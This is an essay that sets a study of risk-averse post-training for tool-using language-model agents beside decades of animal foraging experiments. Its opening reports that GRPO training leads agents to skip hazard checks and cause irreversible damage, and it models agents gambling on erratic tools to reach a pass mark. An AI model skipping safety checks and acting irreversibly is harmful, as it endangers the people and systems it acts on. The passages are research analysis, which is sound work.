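*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a risk-averse objective on agents that face this kind of choice. Its benchmark, SafeTask, contains 1,295 tool-use tasks with harmless requests. About 12% of attempts contain a hidden hazard, which makes acting without checking likely to cause irreversible damage. Each check slightly reduces the agent's reward. The paper also adapts an existing benchmark, CAPE-Bench, to the same format.

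Tail-Aware Post-training first standardises the rewards in a group of attempts, as GRPO does. It then gives each attempt a weight proportional to e^(βr), where r is the standardised reward and β = −2, so that the worst attempts dominate the update. The weights sum to 1, and an attempt's advantage is 1 minus the product of its weight and the group size.

The next table gives the percentage of attempts with a hazard present in which the agent caused harm.

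| Model and benchmark | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4 | 86.1 | 27.9 |

Training with GRPO removed the checks. TAP reduced harm in every case, but by widely varying amounts. For OLMo on SafeTask, telling the untrained model to be cautious resulted in 80.0% harm, slightly less than after TAP. On CAPE-Bench, OLMo completed 74.6% of the hazard-free tasks after TAP and 84.6% after GRPO, while Qwen completed more after TAP than after GRPO.

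Dong and colleagues attribute GRPO's results to maximising the average reward, since attempts that acted directly earned more on average. When they multiplied the penalties by four and by eight, the agents still rarely checked. The division explains this at least as well, because a learner that only maximised average reward should start checking once the penalty is large enough. Training with a larger penalty and no division would help separate the two explanations.

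In these tasks, the risk-averse agent makes more tool calls because checking protects it from harm. If a call could itself crash the attempt, training on the same objective would lead the agent to make fewer.

Other recent methods use related formulas for different purposes. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponential utility to help models explore, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR, with an adjustable risk level, to steer a model away from its lowest-scoring responses. *RVPO* (2026), from Apple, penalises variance between several scores for the same response, such as scores on different criteria for a medical answer, so it does not directly address how an agent treats a tool that works on one attempt and fails on the next. Its performance rose and fell irregularly as the penalty increased,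 with one training run per setting.

With 0-or-1 rewards, even TAP is not risk-averse within a task. The advantages in a group must sum to zero and equal rewards get equal advantages, so TAP can only multiply GRPO's advantages by a common factor. That factor is largest where failures are rare. In the group of eight where one timeout causes the only failure, that attempt gets −6.87 under TAP instead of −2.65 under GRPO, and the others each get +0.98 instead of +0.38. In a group with four successes and four failures, the advantages barely change. A developer who adopted TAP to make an agent more careful could therefore give even more weight to random timeouts on tasks that the agent already solves.

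## Juncos and the energy budget rule

An agent that tries only to maximise its chance of success can look risk-averse when a question needs few pages and risk-prone when it needs many. Biologists have used the same reasoning for small birds in winter. A bird that cannot feed at night must end the day with enough energy to last until morning, and food beyond that does little for its survival. According to the energy budget rule, such a bird should avoid variable food sources when it expects to get enough energy and seek them when it does not.

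### Two feeders in an aviary

Caraco, Martindale and Whittam ran the first test in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. Clements (1992), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in the blue jay (Cyanocitta crystata)*, describes the design. Hungry birds chose between two feeding stations at opposite ends of a small aviary. One station gave the same number of seeds on every visit, such as three. The other gave a varying number with the same average, such as none or six with equal chance. The birds first had to use both stations, and then chose freely. They preferred the constant station when they could expect to meet their energy needs, and the variable one when they could not.

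A second test, reported in Caraco's *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981), consisted of 84 experiments on four dark-eyed juncos. In an aviary at 10°C, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight, and it ate 163 of them in the first ninety minutes. To control the bird's hunger, the experimenters then withheld food for one to four hours and afterwards fed it at a fixed rate. From that rate, Caraco could calculate whether the bird was on course to get the other 602 seeds before the lights went out.

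| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds expected by lights-out (602 needed) | Experiments where birds preferred the constant station | No clear preference | Preferred the variable station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

In each experiment, a bird made 24 forced visits, 12 to each station, and then 25 free choices. Caraco counted a preference if the bird picked one station in at least 18 of the free choices. The forced visits make the hot stove effect an unlikely explanation, because a bird that had bad luck at the variable station had to keep going back to it.

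Only two of the four birds were tested on both positive and negative energy budgets, and both had the positive budget first. Clements points out a more serious flaw in the early junco experiments. After each visit, the birds waited at least 30 seconds, plus another 30 for every seed they had eaten, so the station with a variable number of seeds also had variable waits. Animals usually prefer variable delays to fixed ones, so the hungry juncos may have chosen that station for its waits rather than its seeds. This would not explain why well-fed juncos avoided the same station.

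A 1990 experiment varied the energy needs of yellow-eyed juncos by changing the temperature. The birds again chose between three seeds and a gamble on none or six. At 19°C, an average of three seeds per trial was enough for them, and they preferred the constant option. At 1°C, the same average was too little to maintain their weight, and they preferred the gamble. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, considers this experiment the clearest demonstration of the effect.

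### Minimising the chance of a shortfall

Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, suggests that juncos may not be maximising their average intake at all, but minimising the chance of falling short of some critical amount of food. Stephens had derived the energy budget rule from this idea in 1981. The model describes a bird whose energy reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The bird survives the night if its reserves exceed a requirement R, so

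chance of a shortfall = Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

A larger σ brings the fraction (R − μ)/σ closer to zero. This raises the chance of a shortfall if the bird expects more than it needs, because the fraction is negative, and lowers the chance if the bird expects less than it needs, because the fraction is positive. Suppose two feeding options both have a mean of 100, with standard deviations of 5 and 20.

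| Requirement | Shortfall with the steady option (σ = 5) | Shortfall with the variable option (σ = 20) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.3% | 31% | Steady |
| 110 | 98% | 69% | Variable |

The bird maximises its chance of success, like an agent rewarded only for correct answers, and the energy requirement alone produces both its caution and its gambling. Autzen (2023) notes in *The two faces of risk* that a gambling junco seeks risk in the sense of variability but avoids it in the everyday sense, because the gamble gives it the lowest chance of dying.

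A bird following this logic will sometimes choose the option that yields less food on average. In Clements's example, an animal needs two more units of energy to survive and has time to visit one more patch. One patch yields zero or ten units with equal chance, and the other yields two or four. The first averages five units and the second only three, but the animal is certain to survive if it picks the second. If it needed five units, it would have to pick the first, because the second yields at most four.

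In Stephens's model, the bird commits to one option for the whole day. In *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, Houston and Rosenström (2023) explain that the rule still holds when the bird can choose again after each visit, as long as it keeps updating what it expects to have by dusk. An unlucky visit to the variable option leaves it further behind, so it has more reason to gamble again. The rule therefore never predicts that an animal will leave a variable option because of a loss. Yet rats, monkeys and people often leave after a loss and stay after a win. This pattern is much closer to how an agent behaves when it drops a tool after a timeout, and explaining it requires a theory of how animals learn.

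### How often animals switch

The junco experiments prompted many similar ones. In 1996, Kacelnik and Bateson tabulated 59 studies covering 28 species of insects, fish, birds and mammals. According to Bateson's summary, animals in most of the studies showed some sensitivity to variability, and animals were usually risk-averse when the amount of food varied. Bateson also reports "a strong suggestion" that the direction of preference depended on the energy budget. But at least 22 of the studies did not manipulate the budget, so they couldn't have shown a switch in preference.

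A 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden covered 35 studies that manipulated the energy budget. According to Houston and Rosenström, only 10 of them (29%) found the predicted switch.

The rule failed in several ways. Bateson reports two experiments in which changing how much food starlings got did not affect their preferences. Clements's five blue jays preferred the constant option under all six reward conditions. Gregory (1995), in *"Risk-Sensitivity" in a Rat Population Under Interval Schedules of Reinforcement*, lists experiments in which rats stayed risk-averse whether or not they were getting enough food, and others in which grey jays always chose the more variable of two options. In Gregory's own experiment, rats that could feed around the clock were risk-prone when food was plentiful and became less so as it ran short, the reverse of what the rule predicts. However, Gregory varied the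 time between rewards, so this is a weaker test of a rule about amounts.

Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, found support for the energy budget rule. They trained 46 wild-caught lizards to associate one colour of dish with always getting two mealworms and another with getting either none or four. They then gave each lizard 28 trials. A satiated group had trials every day, and a starved group went 48 hours without food between trial days. On average, satiated lizards chose the constant dish 9.9 times and the variable dish 7.3 times, while starved lizards chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times.

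Both differences are statistically significant but small. The starved lizards picked the variable dish in about 57% of their choices, whereas the three juncos on a negative budget averaged between 77% and 92%. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure the lizards' energy budgets, and the two groups' changes in body mass did not differ significantly. So the starved lizards were hungrier, but it isn't clear that they were heading for a shortfall. Hunger also did not make them choose more often. In both groups, the average lizard made no choice in more than a third of its trials. An experiment on unreliable tools would also need to measure preference separately from number of attempts, since an agent could change which tool it prefers without changing how many calls it makes.

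### Replies from the rule's defenders

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, argue that counting only 10 supporting studies out of 35 makes the rule look weaker than it is, because the rival theory does no better on the same studies. That theory holds that risk aversion is a side effect of how animals perceive amounts. It predicts that animals will be risk-averse whatever their energy budget, which 8 of the 35 studies found. The remaining 17 fit neither theory.

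Body size may explain some of the failures. Stephens's model concerns a small bird that can starve in a single night. Kacelnik and Bateson noticed that the experiments with negative results tended to use larger species, which can survive a day with too little food. Clements offers the same explanation for the blue jays.

Lim and colleagues' main proposal is a "gradual" budget rule. They measure the pressure to choose correctly as the difference in survival between the variable option and a constant one. Suppose the constant option always gives 100, and the variable one averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20.

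| Requirement | Survival with the constant option | Survival with the variable option | Cost of choosing wrongly, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| 90 | 100% | 69% | 31 |
| 110 | 0% | 31% | 31 |
| 140 | 0% | 2% | 2 |

Whatever it chooses, a bird that needs 60 will almost certainly survive and one that needs 140 will almost certainly die. Natural selection would have little effect on the choice in either case, so a bird that is indifferent or has the "wrong" preference is not strong evidence against the rule. A fair test has to put the animal close to its requirement.

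This is a reasonable point about the failures, but it makes the original successes harder to explain. Caraco's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a dark-eyed junco on the positive budget had fed only at the variable station, getting none or six seeds each time, until the lights went out. About 300 visits would have brought it 900 seeds on average, with a standard deviation of 52. Its chance of getting fewer than the 602 it needed would have been below one in a hundred million. On the negative budget it would have made about 90 visits, and even six seeds on every one of them would have given it only 540. The choice of station therefore made almost no difference to survival in the two conditions where the birds had strong preferences. On the balanced budget, where it could have mattered a great deal, they were indifferent more often than not. (Caraco's estimate of the daily requirement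 had a standard error of about 40 seeds, so those birds could have been on either side of the line.)

Juncos may have evolved where a few lucky finds determine how well a bird does that day, and they may follow a rule of thumb suited to those conditions. Houston and Rosenström similarly remark that experimenters' predictions may not capture the environment an animal has evolved to expect. If so, the aviary juncos were applying their rule where it no longer helped them, and the worry is that agents trained on broken tools will do the same.

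Other defences add factors that Stephens's model leaves out. If a bird can starve during the day as well as at night, it may do best to avoid variable food even on a negative budget, because one bad run would kill it before dusk. If it needs a second, higher level of reserves to breed, a well-fed bird just below that level should gamble. A model with both a survival and a breeding threshold can explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred a moderately variable option to both a steadier and a more variable one. In a model that Autzen discusses, the chance of dying from other causes, such as predators, gives well-fed animals another reason to gamble, since they may not live long enough to reach the breeding threshold by safer means.

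Each addition is biologically plausible, but together they are compatible with almost any preference on almost any energy budget, unless the experimenter measures the thresholds beforehand. Houston and Rosenström conclude that the field still has no simple, general account of risk-sensitive foraging that fits the data.

Part of the disagreement is about how to count studies. Sorting them by whether they found a switch ignores the strength of the preference. Shafir (2000), in *Risk-sensitive foraging*, re-analysed a large set of published studies using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Among animals that feed on nectar, preferences were much stronger when the coefficient was higher. The effect was not significant in other animals, but the experiments on them had covered only a narrow range of coefficients. Some studies may therefore have found no preference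 because their options differed too little.

Caraco also published a reviewer's objection that is relevant to long training runs. The juncos lived in a good environment that suddenly turned bad for a few hours. An animal in a permanently poor environment might do better to cut its energy needs and stay cautious than to gamble every day.

### A pass mark instead of nightfall

The requirement can be something other than food. *Sex differences in risk sensitivity under positive and negative budgets* describes a computer task in which people chose between a fixed and a variable number of points, under conditions designed to imitate positive and negative energy budgets. The men were risk-averse on the positive budget and risk-prone on the negative one.

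A pass mark could play the same role in agent training. Suppose an agent writes research reports whose quality varies continuously, but the grader gives a reward of 1 to reports above a certain quality and 0 to the rest. Reports written with a steady tool have an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. Reports written with an erratic tool, which sometimes finds excellent material and sometimes fails, have an average quality of 95 and a standard deviation of 20.

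| Pass mark | Reports that pass with the steady tool | Reports that pass with the erratic tool |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 98% | 60% |
| 110 | 2% | 23% |

The agent should avoid the erratic tool when the pass mark is 90 but prefer it when the pass mark is 110, even though that tool is worse on average and less predictable. If the agent tried both tools equally often with a pass mark of 110, about 91% of its passes would come from the erratic one, and GRPO would make the choices in those passing attempts more likely. The foraging model therefore predicts that an agent that usually fails will gamble rather than be cautious, though this is an inference from the model and not a finding about agents.

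The prediction applies only if quality varies by degree but the reward is all-or-nothing. If the reward were the quality score, the agent would earn more reward with the steady tool.

The erratic option must also offer a better chance of passing, and unreliability alone does not guarantee that. For example, when 10% of calls were fatal, the 3-call plan still did better than the 12-call plan, although both usually failed. An agent gains nothing from extra calls that can only ruin an attempt, however badly it is doing.

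Gambling can involve many tool calls or few. An agent with little chance of reaching the pass mark by careful work might do best with a long search through an unreliable database, or with a bold guess after one call. The model ranks options by their chance of reaching the mark, regardless of how many calls they take.

If the inference is right, the agent's preference between an erratic tool and a steady one should change during training. It should favour the erratic tool early on, when most of its reports fail, and the steady one once its reports usually pass. A developer who saw use of the erratic tool fall late in training might conclude that accumulated failures had made the agent timid, when it had instead become good enough to pass without taking the risk.

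An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by raising the pass mark while leaving the tools and their failure rates unchanged. An agent that dropped the erratic tool because it no longer needed it should start using it again, while an agent held back by the hot stove effect should continue to avoid it. This test only works if the first agent still tries the tool often enough to discover that using it now improves its chance of passing.

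## Variable delays and early departure in starlings and rats

The juncos took risks on how much food a visit would bring, but tools also vary in how long they take to respond. In Kacelnik and Bateson's survey, animals were usually risk-averse when the amount of food varied. According to Houston and Rosenström, however, animals almost always preferred variable delays to fixed ones.

### Starlings that chose the longer average wait

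Bateson and Kacelnik (1995), in *Preferences for fixed and variable food sources*, gave six wild-caught starlings a choice between two coloured keys. The fixed key always gave five units of food 20 seconds after a peck. The variable key gave the same amount after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal chance. The average wait on the variable key was 31.5 seconds, and a bird that always chose it would get about 15% less food per minute. In a second treatment, the wait was always 20 seconds and the variable key gave three or seven units instead of five.

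Before each free choice, the birds had to complete eight forced trials, four with each key, so none could stop trying a key after bad luck. In the last three sessions, all six chose the variable delay almost every time. When the amount varied, none had a significant preference, but there were signs that they mildly disliked the variable option. All six took longer to start a forced trial with a variable amount, and they pecked slightly less while they waited for the food.

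The birds had learned both delays. During long waits, their pecking peaked at about 2.5 seconds, dropped almost to nothing when no food came, and rose again as the wait neared 60.5 seconds.

When only the fixed-delay key was available, the birds took about 25 seconds to start the trial, compared with less than 5 for the variable key. Counting those pauses, the variable key brought slightly more food per minute, which could explain why the birds preferred it. But the birds presumably hesitated because they already disliked the fixed key, so Bateson and Kacelnik regard this explanation as circular.

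In a follow-up with the same six birds, *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) measured the strength of the preference. They shortened the fixed delay by a second whenever a bird chose the variable key twice in a row, and lengthened it when the bird chose the fixed key twice. The fixed delay settled at an average of 5.61 seconds, which means the starlings treated a certain wait of that length as about as good as an even chance of 2.5 or 60.5 seconds.

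The energy budget rule does not seem to explain this. Bateson and Kacelnik (1997), in *Starlings' preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food*, tested twelve birds with choices that each led to a chain of six small meals. In the variable chain, every delay was 3 or 18 seconds. For half the birds the two strictly alternated, so the total wait never varied, and for the other half the order was largely random. A bird that cared only about the average would have treated the variable chain as equal to a fixed delay of 10.5 seconds. While the experimenters adjusted the fixed delay after every choice, it averaged 8.0 seconds in the predictable group and 5.5 in the unpredictable one. The birds therefore liked variable delays even when luck played no part, although unpredictability strengthened the preference. Doubling the size of the meals, which should have moved the birds from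 a negative to a positive energy budget, had no significant effect. (Every variable chain began with a short delay, which may have added to its appeal.)

### Why variable waits attract and variable meals don't

One explanation is that food loses most of its value in the first few seconds of waiting. Cutting a 20-second wait to 2.5 seconds then gains more than stretching it to 60.5 seconds loses. From experiments on pigeons, the psychologist James Mazur derived the formula

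value = A / (1 + KD)

where A is the value of the food if it came at once, D is the delay in seconds, and K is a constant that was close to 1 in the pigeons. With A and K both set to 1, food after 2.5 seconds is worth 0.29, after 20 seconds 0.05 and after 60.5 seconds 0.02. The variable key averages 0.15, three times as much as the fixed one. A certain delay of 5.6 seconds has the same value, which is almost exactly where the starlings settled. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since K came from another species.

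For amounts, the curve bends the other way. If each extra mouthful is worth less than the last, an animal loses more value when the amount drops from five units to three than it gains when the amount rises from five to seven, so it should prefer the fixed amount. Houston and Rosenström object that this reasoning assumes animals average the values of past outcomes. A learner that gives recent outcomes more weight can become risk-averse or risk-prone, depending on the order of good and bad outcomes.

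In 1995, Bateson and Kacelnik favoured an explanation based on memory. In their account, a bird remembers quantities with an error proportional to their size, and compares two options by recalling one past experience of each. Its memories of a variable option cluster tightly around the low value and spread widely around the high one, so more than half the time it recalls a lower value for the variable option than for the fixed one. This would make the variable option seem better when delays vary and worse when amounts of food vary.

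This predicts the right directions but not the strength of the preference for variable delays. Houston and Rosenström cite an estimated error of 40% for starlings. With that error, a bird should choose the fixed amount about 54% of the time and the variable delay about 52% of the time. The 54% is consistent with the starlings' mild dislike of variable amounts, but the 52% is far below their near-exclusive choice of variable delays. The predicted figure is low because a bird would recall the 60-second wait half the time.

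### A time limit reverses the preference

The same effect appears in a simpler calculation. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value with every step of waiting, so that after d steps it is worth 0.9^d. A fixed delay of 5 steps is worth 0.59. An even chance of 1 or 9 steps has the same average delay but is worth more, at (0.90 + 0.39)/2 = 0.64.

If a time limit cuts off any delay longer than 8 steps and the learner then gets nothing, the fixed option is still worth 0.59, but the variable option loses half its rewards and its value falls to 0.45.

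| Time limit | Always 5 steps | 1 or 9 steps | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.64 | Variable |
| 8 steps | 0.59 | 0.45 | Fixed |
| 4 steps | 0 | 0.45 | Variable |

In the last row, the limit is so tight that only the variable option can yield a reward, just as only the variable feeder can save a junco that would otherwise run short of food.

Without a time limit, a learner that discounts delayed rewards should therefore prefer a tool that is sometimes quick and sometimes slow to one that is always moderately slow. If a time limit cuts off only the variable tool's slow answers, the learner should avoid that tool. An experimenter could test this by changing the time limit while keeping the delays the same.

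GRPO, as described earlier, has no discount, so a correct answer earns 1 whether it took ten steps or a hundred. Without a limit on steps, both tools in the example are worth 1, and an agent has no reason to prefer either. With a limit of 8 steps, the erratic tool is worth 0.5 and the other is still worth 1, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the erratic tool but none to prefer it. The agent would have a reason to prefer the erratic tool if the sandbox had a 10% chance of crashing at every step. The erratic tool would then succeed at a rate of 0.64 and the other at 0.59, the same values that discounting gave.

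The agent also needs a way to notice delay. Because a language model reads text, a result that took a minute looks the same as one that took a second, unless the software reports the time or makes the agent spend turns checking whether the result is ready. Training can still penalise choosing a slow tool when a time limit ends the attempt, but the agent may not know during the attempt that it is running late.

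Cutting a call short can also be the best policy. Suppose the agent can cancel the erratic tool's call after one step and try again, with an even chance of a quick answer each time. The value v of repeating this satisfies v = 0.9(0.5 + 0.5v), which gives 0.82, more than the agent would get by waiting for either tool. The agent would then abandon half its calls even though it relies on the tool completely. But if the server is slow because it is overloaded, the next try will probably be slow too, and most of the advantage disappears.

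### Interruption as a reason to discount

A wild animal that waits for food may never get it. *Interruptions to foraging and learning in a changing environment* (1999) lists escape from predators, bad weather and displacement by competitors among the possible interruptions. If the risk of interruption is the same at every moment, delayed food loses the same proportion of its value with each step, as in the calculation above. Kagel, Green and Caraco (1986), in *When foragers discount the future*, suggested that discounting might be an adaptation to this kind of uncertainty, but could not rule out that it was simply a limit on how efficiently animals forage.

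A constant risk conflicts with the result that Kagel and colleagues considered the strongest evidence. In a 1981 experiment, animals preferred a small, early reward to a larger, later one when both waits were short, but switched to the larger reward when both waits were long. If the risk is 10% per step, adding ten steps to both waits multiplies both values by 0.35, so their order stays the same. Mazur's formula allows the switch. With K at 1 per step, two units after one step are worth more than three after six, but when both waits are ten steps longer, the three units are worth more. Kagel and colleagues modified the standard economic model of discounting to allow for such reversals.

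The risk of interruption would also have to be absurdly high to explain the starlings' preference. For a constant risk to make a certain delay of 5.61 seconds equal to an even chance of 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, the bird would have to face about a 20% chance of interruption every second. It would then have roughly a 1% chance of getting food that took 20 seconds to arrive. In the experiments, thousands of trials had always ended in food.

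Defenders of the idea can reply that animals evolved to expect interruptions. In 1990, Stephens thought interruption was the most reasonable explanation, but that the preference for quick food was too strong and persistent for it to be the whole story. Stephens later helped test the explanation in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis* (Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues, 2008), which varied how often interruptions occurred and how long they lasted while captive blue jays chose between rewards. The results did not support the hypothesis.

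That result is evidence against interruption as the reason animals are impatient, but the arithmetic still holds for any learner whose attempts are cut off. Bateson and Kacelnik (1997) suggest that the impatience may be a by-product of associative learning, which evolved to detect what causes what. An action followed quickly by food would then get more credit than one followed by the same food a minute later. Since GRPO credits every token in an attempt equally, there is no obvious reason to expect an agent trained with it to inherit this bias.

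### The marginal value theorem

Each starling committed itself with a single peck. An animal feeding in a patch of berries has to decide when to leave, and the standard model of that decision is the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov proposed in 1976. It says that an animal should leave a patch when the rate at which it is finding food there falls to the average rate it can get in the environment as a whole, including the time it spends travelling. If all patches are alike, g(t) is the food gained in t minutes and T is the travel time, the best moment to leave satisfies

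g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

where g′(t) is the rate of gain at that moment.

Suppose a patch yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 6, 4 and 2.

| Minutes in each patch | Berries per patch | Berries per minute, 1 minute of travel | Berries per minute, 5 minutes of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

If travel takes one minute, the animal should leave after two minutes of feeding, because a third would bring only 4 berries, less than the average of 5.3 per minute. If travel takes five minutes, it should feed for three.

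Stephens thought that this link between longer travel and longer stays might be the most general finding in the field. But of 125 studies of the theorem and a related model of prey choice, only 11 unambiguously matched the exact predictions, although most had not set out to test them. Recent work, such as *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments* (Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool, 2026), still starts from the theorem.

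The theorem assumes that the animal already knows how good the patches are. Real foragers have to find out, and some leave after a run of bad luck. Stephens describes blue jays feeding from a patch that always ran out after a fixed number of prey. The jays could have known exactly when to leave by counting prey. They did use counting, but they also left if they had gone too long without food. Leaving after a long gap makes sense if patches change, but it makes an animal more likely to leave a good patch too early.

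### Rats in risky patches

Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, studied unreliable food delivery in a patch that depleted. Four rats collected sucrose pellets in two arenas joined by a corridor. In a standard patch, pellets fell one at a time, at first every 15 seconds and then less often the longer the rat stayed. A risky patch followed the same schedule, but the experimenters randomly cancelled half the deliveries and doubled the rest, so the average was the same.

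A rat that left a patch had to wait in the corridor, for 5 seconds in some sessions and 30 in others, before the door opened to the other patch, where the food had been renewed. Because the patches alternated, a rat could leave the risky patch early but could not avoid it altogether. The data covered 64 half-hour sessions and 578 visits.

When travel times were short, the rats spent less time in risky patches than in standard ones (P = 0.03). The test statistic implies a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, assuming the test compared separate visits, as its degrees of freedom suggest. When travel times were long, there was no detectable difference (P = 0.81). The interaction between travel time and patch type was also significant (P = 0.01). These are modest effects from four animals, and the follow-up tests treated repeated visits by the same rat as independent.

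Garcia and Wikenheiser attribute the pattern to how rich the environment was. The rats earned an average of 70 pellets in sessions with short travel and 61 in those with long travel, and they tolerated risk better when food was scarcer. Garcia and Wikenheiser consider this contrary to the energy budget rule, although the rats' behavior changed in the direction the rule predicts. The experiment is a poor test of the rule because the rats got extra chow outside the task and were never in danger of starving.

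The rats might have left a patch whenever they had gone a certain time without food, which could explain the result without any attitude to risk. In a risky patch, there was a 25% chance that the next two scheduled deliveries would both fail, so a rat following this rule would leave risky patches sooner. If long travel made the rat more patient, fewer gaps would be long enough to make it leave. Garcia and Wikenheiser acknowledge that their risky schedule varied both the size and the timing of rewards, so they cannot say which mattered. Comparing how long the rats had gone without food when they left each type of patch would help test this explanation.

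On average, the rats stayed too long in every condition, even when they left the risky patch sooner. In simulations, the best length of stay was 89 seconds with short travel and 147 seconds with long travel. The rats' first visits were close to the best length or below it, but by the fourth visit they were staying around 50% too long. So with short travel, unreliable delivery brought them closer to the best policy. Similarly, an agent that makes fewer calls to an unreliable tool may have been making too many before. To find out, researchers would have to compare its number of calls with the best number.

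### What counts as travel for an agent

The closest thing to travel time in agent training is the set-up needed to change tools within an attempt. An agent that gives up on an unreliable search engine and turns to a database may spend four turns learning how the database is organised before it can run a useful query. If the number of turns is fixed, it then has four fewer for the rest of the task. By the logic of the marginal value theorem, the agent should stay longer with a deteriorating tool when the alternative takes longer to set up. If agents behaved like the rats, they would abandon unreliable tools mainly when switching required little set-up.

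The comparison between foraging animals and agents fails when an agent ends its attempt. A rat that leaves a patch early reaches a full one sooner, but an agent that stops early is graded on what it has done. GRPO rewards success per attempt rather than per hour, so the agent gains nothing from the time it saves. The theorem can justify switching tools early, but it justifies stopping early only if the developer penalizes each call or the time taken.

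The agent also gets no reward along the way comparable to the rats' pellets, so it has to judge from a tool's results whether the tool is still worth using. An experimenter could make the first tool's results more or less erratic without changing their average, and also vary how many turns a second tool takes to set up. If the agent left the erratic version sooner than the steadier one only when the second tool was quick to set up, it would be behaving like the rats, and its early departures would be weak evidence that it had become timid in general.

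## Bees and ants: avoiding risk without an objective that penalises it

A learner can come to avoid an erratic option just by going back to whatever has rewarded it well recently, even when it has no energy requirement to meet, no time limit and no objective that penalises variance. Bumblebees and simulations of them show how this works.

### Bumblebees among paper flowers

*Animal Choice Behavior and the Evolution of Cognitive Architecture* (Real, 1991) describes experiments in a netted enclosure with 100 blue and 100 yellow cardboard flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of diluted honey. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so both colours averaged 2. Five marked bees entered one at a time, and each visited about 40 flowers per trip. They made 84% of their visits to blue flowers. When Real swapped the contents of the two colours, they made 77%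 of their visits to yellow. On each trip the bees chose at random at first and developed a preference as they visited more flowers.

The bees preferred the constant colour even when none of the variable flowers were empty. In a second version, a third of the variable flowers held 5 microlitres and the rest held 0.5, and the bees made about 62% of their visits to the constant colour.

Real then measured how much extra nectar would make up for the variability. Flowers of one colour always held 0.5 microlitres, and Real adjusted the nectar in the other colour until the bees visited both equally. According to the line Real fitted to these results, the bees valued the constant 0.5 microlitres as much as a variable flower that averaged four times that amount (2 microlitres, with a standard deviation of 2.7).

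Real's own explanation is that a bee's rate of energy gain at a flower rises more slowly than the amount of nectar, because a bigger drop takes longer to drink. Suppose a bee takes 2 seconds to reach a flower and 1 second to drink each microlitre. A constant flower yields 2 microlitres in 4 seconds, or 0.5 per second. A variable flower yields 0.75 per second when full and nothing when empty, and a bee that averages those rates flower by flower gets 0.25. But three variable flowers, one full and two empty, together yield 6 microlitres in 12 seconds, the same 0.5 per second as the constant flowers. The bee would collect nectar just as fast from the variable flowers, which look worse only because of how it averages. When Real simulated trips of 36 visits, the bees' actual choices fitted best if they averaged over one or two flowers at a time, and worst if they averaged over the whole trip.

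### A learning rule with a short memory

Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, showed that this bias doesn't require a curved relation between nectar and energy. In the simplified version of their model, a bee keeps one number for each colour, W, which is the nectar it expects there. After landing on a flower and receiving reward R, it changes that colour's number:

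new W = W + η(R − W)

The learning rate η sets how much one visit changes the estimate. The bee then tends to choose the colour with the higher W, and the W for the other colour stays the same.

Suppose one colour always gives 0.5 and the other gives 1 or nothing with equal chance. At η = 0.8, a bee that expects 0.5 from the variable colour will expect 0.9 after one full flower and 0.1 after one empty flower. A bee that expects 0.9 soon returns to the variable colour, where an empty flower may correct its optimism, but one that expects 0.1 mostly stays with the constant colour, so its pessimism lasts.

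Niv and colleagues derived the long-run share of visits to the variable colour. If p(W) is the chance of choosing it when the estimate is W, the bee makes 1/p(W) choices on average before its next visit, and so

share of visits = 1 / E[1/p(W)]

The next table applies this formula to a bee whose chance of choosing the variable colour rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, from 10% when it expects nothing to 90% when it expects 1.

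| Learning rate | Estimate after one empty flower, starting from 0.5 | Visits to the variable colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 18% |

At a learning rate of 1, the bee remembers only its last visit. It takes 1.1 choices on average to return after a full flower and ten after an empty one. Niv and colleagues proved that the variable option's share of choices is below half for any learning rate above zero and falls as the rate rises. The proof assumes that the other option is constant and makes a mild assumption about the shape of p.

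The high learning rates evolved in simulation. The researchers bred simulated bees for 500 generations, selecting only for nectar collected, in a world where the flower colour with more nectar changed partway through each bee's life. Five of the ten runs produced bees that learned, with rates of around 0.8, because a bee that learned slowly would have kept visiting the wrong colour after the change. Those bees then preferred flowers with a constant amount of nectar in a test where both colours gave the same amount on average.

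The constant colour had also been the richer one during breeding, so the bees might have inherited a preference for constant rewards. To test this, Niv and colleagues bred new populations in which both colours gave constant rewards that differed only in amount. These bees also avoided variable flowers the first time they encountered them.

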